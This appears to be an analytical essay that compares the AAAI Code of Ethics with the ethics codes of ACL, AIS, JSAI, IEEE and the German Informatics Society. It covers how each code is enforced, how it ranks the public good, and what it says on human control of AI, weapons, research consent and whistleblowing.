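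One of the exceptional cases concerned an AI system that used sensitive images of people. The paper was technically strong, and the chairs would otherwise have clearly accepted it. Its authors had obtained some consent and were willing to make some of the changes the chairs requested. But they had collected the images without prior approval from an institutional review board, which examines research on human subjects, and it was unclear whether the people pictured understood how the authors would use the images. After long discussions and advice from the Ethics Committee, the chairs rejected the paper and told the authors to return to their review board before resubmitting.

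The chairs applied a stricter standard than the legal test in Principle 1.6. Leyton-Brown did not report that the authors had broken any law, but the chairs still thought the consent and oversight inadequate. They also acted without the support of two-thirds of the Council or a formal hearing, since rejecting a paper is not a finding that its authors broke the code. This makes paper review a quicker and more usable check than Principle 4.2, but it covers only work that researchers submit, and authors can take a rejected paper elsewhere.

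Leyton-Brown thought ethics statements were useful mainly because they made authors stop and think, which had led some to change or withdraw papers before review. He worried that they might become empty displays of virtue. His account doesn't mention the AAAI Code, and it is unclear whether the Ethics Committee used the Code when giving advice.

AAAI cites the code in its rules for AAAI-27, its February 2027 conference. The organisers are continuing a trial of AI-assisted peer review that began with AAAI-26, but only humans will decide which papers to accept, "in compliance with" the AAAI Code and its publication policies. The rule is sensible, but the code doesn't clearly require it. Principle 2.4 asks professionals to seek and provide review without specifying who or what should make the decision. The strongest support is probably the passage on machine learning in 2.5. AAAI seems to be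 reading the code broadly here, and treating it as a limit on its own conduct as well as its members'.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that documents like this one would achieve less than their authors hoped. Statements of AI ethics had converged on principles close to those of medical ethics, but in medicine these principles are supported by institutions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have fiduciary duties, which legally require them to put patients' interests first. They also have long-established professional norms and tested methods for turning principles into practice, and they are accountable to courts and professional bodies when they fail.

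AAAI's powers address only a small part of this argument. The society can investigate a member and impose a penalty, which is more than many publishers of AI principles can do. But it cannot stop an engineer it expels from building the same system, and most employers would never hear about the expulsion. Doctors, by contrast, generally need a licence to practise, which a regulator can take away. The code makes the public good paramount, but it gives the public no right to sue a professional who ignores it.

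Mittelstadt's argument is weaker for academic researchers. They need conferences to publish in and colleagues willing to work with them, so a rejected paper or a ban from AAAI's events is a real penalty. The argument is strongest for engineers in companies, who may never submit a paper and may have the most influence over which systems reach the public.

The law has changed more than professional discipline since 2019. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act put duties on companies that develop AI, and public authorities can penalise companies that break them. These laws fill some of the gap in legal accountability that Mittelstadt identified, and they apply whether or not anyone at the company belongs to AAAI. But neither law creates a licence for AI professionals or a body that can bar an individual from the field, so his comparison with medicine still holds on that point.

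## How the code compares with those of other societies

AAAI's code is more comparable to those of other computing and engineering societies than to medicine's, because these societies, like AAAI, cannot bar anyone from the field. Some reused ACM's text, as AAAI did, and others wrote their own.

### Societies that reused ACM's text

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for researchers in language and computing, made the fewest changes to the ACM Code. ACL adopts the 22 June 2018 version and tells readers to take "ACM member" as "ACL member". It reworded only Principle 4.2. Members should still consider reporting a breach, "which may result in remedial action", but ACL names no committee, procedure or penalty in that principle.

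The Association for Information Systems (AIS), whose members study how organisations use computing, made more changes. AIS adopted its version on 14 December 2019, almost 11 months after AAAI, and changed the title but not the content in December 2023. The AIS version replaces "computing professional" with "AIS members" in most places, which partly reverses ACM's move from a pledge by members to a standard for an occupation. Some edits narrow the text. AAAI's 1.3 says professionals should not misrepresent any organisation's policies, but the AIS version mentions only AIS's policies, so only the general ban on misleading claims applies to a member who misstates an employer's policy.

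Both societies kept ACM's test in 1.6 of "legitimate ends" and respect for people's rights, while AAAI replaced it with a legal test. This weakens the case for AAAI's wording, because AIS can also expel members for a breach and so had the same reason to worry that "legitimate ends" was too vague.

The difference matters to people who belong to more than one society. Suppose a member of both AAAI and ACL wants to train a model on posts from a support forum for people with depression, in a country where this is legal. The project passes the opening test in section 1.6 of AAAI's code, but ACL's code also requires the researcher to ask whether it violates the rights of the people who wrote the posts. It is sensible to follow the stricter code, since a lawful project that respects those rights satisfies both.

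Apart from such differences, reusing ACM's text gives researchers a shared standard. The principles have the same numbers in all these codes, and ACM's case studies are useful to members of every society that borrowed its text. But a shared text addresses each field's own problems less fully. ACM's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination includes military status and union membership but not language or dialect. If a speech recogniser fails for speakers of a regional dialect, an ACL member has to argue that this is discrimination based on ethnicity or "any other inappropriate factor". The argument would probably succeed, but linguists writing their own code would almost certainly have included dialect.

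### Codes written independently

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) had a code for AI researchers two years before AAAI did. Its ethics committee wrote a draft in early 2016, discussed it at the society's annual meeting that June, and revised it after online comments and advice from ethics specialists, according to JSAI (2017). The board approved the revised code in 2017.

*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) consists of nine short articles for members of the society (JSAI), who "shall undertake and comply with these guidelines". The Japanese text, *人工知能学会 倫理指針* (2017), is softer, with members endeavouring to act with the guidelines as their guide. Article 1 says in English that members "need to eliminate" threats to human safety, but in Japanese that they strive to do so. Anyone judging a JSAI member's conduct should therefore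 check the Japanese wording first.

JSAI does not appear to have revised the guidelines since. Its list of ethics news from August 2021 to June 2026 includes an April 2023 message about large generative models but no new version of the guidelines.

IEEE, a professional society for electrical and electronics engineers, has a much more general code than AAAI's. Its Code of Ethics is a pledge of ten commitments that begins "We, the members of the IEEE". The only reference to AI is a commitment to improve public understanding of technologies "including intelligent systems". IEEE also expects its employees, and non-members who take part in its activities, to follow the code. The text dates from June 2020, according to a copy provided by Idaho State University.

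IEEE put most of its thinking about AI into a separate document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, which is guidance and not a condition of membership. Its intended readers include policymakers and companies as well as engineers, according to IEEE's member magazine, The Institute (2019).

The German Informatics Society updated its guidelines in June 2018, the same month as ACM. *Approaching Ethical Guidelines for Data Scientists* (Garzcarek and Steuer, 2019) describes them as a preamble and a series of very short sections on professional competence, working conditions, teaching and research, and responsibility to society. None of the sections is specific to data science.

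### Human control and weapons

Under Article 5 of JSAI's guidelines, members acknowledge "their responsibility in keeping AI under control" and always pay attention to "controllability". AAAI's code has no equivalent provision on human control. The closest is Principle 2.5, which covers reassessing unpredictable systems or not deploying them.

Under JSAI's guidelines, a team building an AI agent that can change files on a company's servers must consider whether people can reliably stop the agent. A team following the AAAI Code should reach the same question when it analyzes risks, but could overlook it. But JSAI doesn't tell members what to do if they can't make a system controllable, whereas AAAI names the option of not deploying it.

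Article 9 is the most unusual part of the Japanese guidelines. It requires AI itself to follow the other articles "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". JSAI's ethics committee compared this to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The committee thought the idea would make sense in Japan, where many people grew up with the robot characters Astro Boy and Doraemon, and hoped it would start a discussion about what membership of society means.

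Article 9 doesn't work well as a rule, because JSAI can't discipline a machine. It makes more sense as a design goal for members, who should build systems that protect privacy, treat people fairly and make no false claims. The AAAI Code binds only people, so if an agent deceives a customer, the question is whether its makers took enough care. This is probably the better way to assign responsibility.

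None of the AAAI, JSAI and IEEE codes mentions autonomous weapons, but they differ on intentional harm. Article 2 of the JSAI code forbids members to use AI "with the intention of harming others", directly or indirectly. Read literally, this rules out operating a drone that selects human targets, and "indirectly" may also rule out building one. Principle 1.2 of the AAAI Code permits intentional harm that is ethically justified, as long as those responsible minimise it. IEEE members promise not to injure others through "false or malicious actions" or abuse, which seems to concern personal misconduct more than weapons.

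Luccioni and Bengio (2019), in *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence*, take a firmer position than any of these codes. They hope researchers will see work on lethal autonomous weapons as clearly contrary to fundamental rights, partly because AI could not understand the social context of an attack. They also argue for an international treaty, because a ban can create a stigma even in countries that refuse to sign. Their example is the treaty on anti-personnel mines, after which American companies stopped making such mines although the United States never signed.

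In the same paper, Luccioni and Bengio quote a recommendation from *Ethically Aligned Design* that developers adopt "increased human well-being as a primary success criterion", instead of isolated measures such as accuracy. This could help a team that follows the AAAI Code, which makes the public good the central concern but gives no way to measure it. A team building a tutoring system, for instance, could decide before launch to track pupils' stress as well as their test scores.

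### The public good, the law and speaking up

IEEE members agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". This commitment is as strong as AAAI's ranking of the public good and slightly more definite. JSAI members must contribute to the "public interest of humanity", but JSAI does not rank this duty above the others.

The JSAI guidelines do not rank their articles, which causes trouble when a member finds a dangerous flaw in an employer's product. Article 7 requires members to communicate a warning effectively "to all of society", while Article 2 requires them to respect contracts, which often include a promise of secrecy. Under the AAAI Code, the public good would take priority, though Principle 1.7 limits disclosure of confidential material to appropriate authorities. JSAI's duty to warn is therefore broader, but AAAI gives more guidance on when to bypass a manager.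 IEEE members promise to "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public, but IEEE's code does not specify to whom.

AAAI's code also allows professionals to break rules in more circumstances. Section 2.3 makes an exception when there is a compelling ethical justification, whereas JSAI's members "must respect laws and regulations" and IEEE's agree "to avoid unlawful conduct", without exceptions. Like AAAI, JSAI requires members to handle personal information lawfully, but it also requires them to treat it "appropriately", so a member could object to a project that is lawful.

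Two further provisions in the AAAI Code have no counterpart in JSAI's guidelines or IEEE's code. One is the option not to release a system, in 2.5 and 2.9. The other is the duty in 3.7 to keep monitoring systems that become part of society's infrastructure. AAAI took both from ACM's code, as did ACL and AIS.

### Research data

The AAAI Code is weaker on research, which is odd for a society of researchers. Garzcarek and Steuer compared ACM's code with the American Statistical Association's April 2018 guidelines, which have separate sections on the integrity of data and methods and on responsibilities to research subjects. They found no equally constructive guidance in ACM's code.

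Their criticism also applies to AAAI, which copied that text. AAAI's code forbids fabricating data and asks professionals to understand where personal data came from, but it has no principle on how to treat study participants. When the chairs of AAAI-21 rejected a paper over consent and missing review board approval, they enforced a norm of research ethics that the code barely covers.

The statisticians' guidelines, in turn, do not deal with systems that turn statistical results into automatic decisions, which ACM's code covers better. Garzcarek and Steuer suggest combining the strengths of both, perhaps in the short format of the German guidelines. Until someone does, AI researchers who work with human participants would do well to read the statisticians' guidelines alongside the AAAI Code.

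### What happens after a breach

In 2017, JSAI's ethics committee had no immediate plan to check whether papers or research projects complied with its guidelines, though it would consider a system for doing so if most members and the public wanted one. The committee mainly hoped to reassure people that AI researchers were trying to benefit society.

Garzcarek and Steuer report that the German society gives itself the role of mediator in conflicts that arise from its guidelines. AAAI offers nothing similar. Mediation could help in a dispute that involves no clear breach, such as one between an engineer who wants more safety testing and a manager who thinks the team has done enough. However, it is unlikely to work unless the manager agrees to take part.

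AIS and IEEE have more formal systems. AIS has one committee for members' conduct, another for research conduct, and an online form for reports. It lists censure, suspension and expulsion as possible penalties. The bylaws of IEEE (2022) provide for a hearing board, final action by the society's Board of Directors, and readmission. In 2021 IEEE extended the time limit for reporting ethics violations from two years to five, according to The Institute (2021).

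IEEE also protects people who report misconduct. Its members promise in the code not to retaliate, and a separate policy extends the protection to staff and non-members who raise a concern in good faith. Anyone with personal knowledge of the facts can file a report. Protection from retaliation would help a doctoral student who wants to report a powerful professor, and AAAI could add it in one sentence.

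IEEE's system is less useful for reporting dangerous technology. According to IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report*, the conduct must be clearly connected to the society's policies, operations or interests, and IEEE does not review "potential, hypothetical, or future issues". An engineer who fears that a model will cause harm next year could not ask IEEE to intervene. IEEE might review a colleague's past failure to disclose the danger, since that would already be a breach of the code.

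IEEE sometimes publishes its decisions. In its *notice to membership nov 2023* (2023), IEEE named a senior member whom it had suspended for five years for breaching the part of its code on fair treatment, harassment and injury to others. One case can't show how often IEEE acts, but it does show that a society can disclose a penalty despite the risk of a defamation claim.

| Code | Whom it binds | Content on AI | Rank of the public good | After a breach |
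|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Members, with guidance for all AI professionals | Extra care over machine learning | Paramount | Suspension, expulsion or another penalty |
| ACL | Members | As in the ACM Code | Paramount | Unspecified "remedial action" |
| AIS | Members | As in the ACM Code | Paramount | Censure, suspension, expulsion or another penalty |
| JSAI | Members, and AI systems under Article 9 | Most of the text, including human control and misuse | A duty without a rank | No system for checking compliance planned in 2017 |
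| IEEE | Members, employees and non-members in IEEE activities | Public understanding of intelligent systems | Public safety, health and welfare paramount | Hearing, then penalties up to expulsion |

### Customers and the public

Ranking the public first means little if a code's writers are thinking of their customers. Washington and Kuo (2020), in *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, looked for this problem in ten codes from associations and five from companies, including Google and Microsoft. The sample included JSAI's guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design* and a draft of ACM's 2018 code, but the paper does not list AAAI's code.

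Seven researchers read each document independently, noted which people or organisations the text connected with which actions, and compared their findings every week. Washington and Kuo then counted words across the whole set. One of them also interviewed 30 community organisers and activists about technology and social change.

They concluded that both companies and associations "conflated consumers with society" and paid little attention to who has the power to act. The word counts support the first criticism much better for companies than for associations. "Consumer", "customer", "client" and related words appeared 122 times in the corporate codes and 27 times in the association codes, which is about five times as often in the corporate codes after adjusting for length. Associations also tended to use these words reasonably, to list people to whom a professional owes something.

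The charge does not fit the AAAI Code well. The code refers to the public good nine times, to clients or customers six times, and never to consumers. It lists clients and users alongside "the public" in 2.5, and 3.1 extends to people whom a system affects only indirectly.

Washington and Kuo's deeper objection is that no single public good exists, because technology meant to benefit everyone can harm vulnerable people disproportionately. One of their interviewees campaigns against caste oppression in South Asia. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, met Dalit activists, who belong to the most oppressed castes, to discuss their safety on the platform. He was photographed holding their poster against caste hierarchy. After an online backlash, the company's head of legal affairs apologised for the photograph and said Twitter had failed to be impartial. The activist saw this impartiality as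 siding with the people who harassed them.

Principle 1.1 of the AAAI Code gives priority to the less advantaged when groups' interests conflict, so an AI professional at Twitter could have cited it to argue that the activists' safety mattered more than appearing neutral. But it leaves the professional to decide who is less advantaged and what they need. The organisers wanted companies to build lasting relationships with the people affected, while AAAI recommends review by stakeholders only "whenever appropriate".

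The complaint about power fits the AAAI Code best. Washington and Kuo point out that some codes seem to address a consultant who can turn down work, although many technologists have employers who control what they do. Principle 2.6 has this weakness because it lets professionals refuse an assignment on ethical grounds but does nothing for those who lose their jobs for refusing.

Washington and Kuo prefer the Safe Face Pledge, in which organisations themselves make public commitments about their use of facial analysis. AAAI already holds sponsors to its events code, and it could similarly ask them to promise not to punish employees who follow the AAAI Code.
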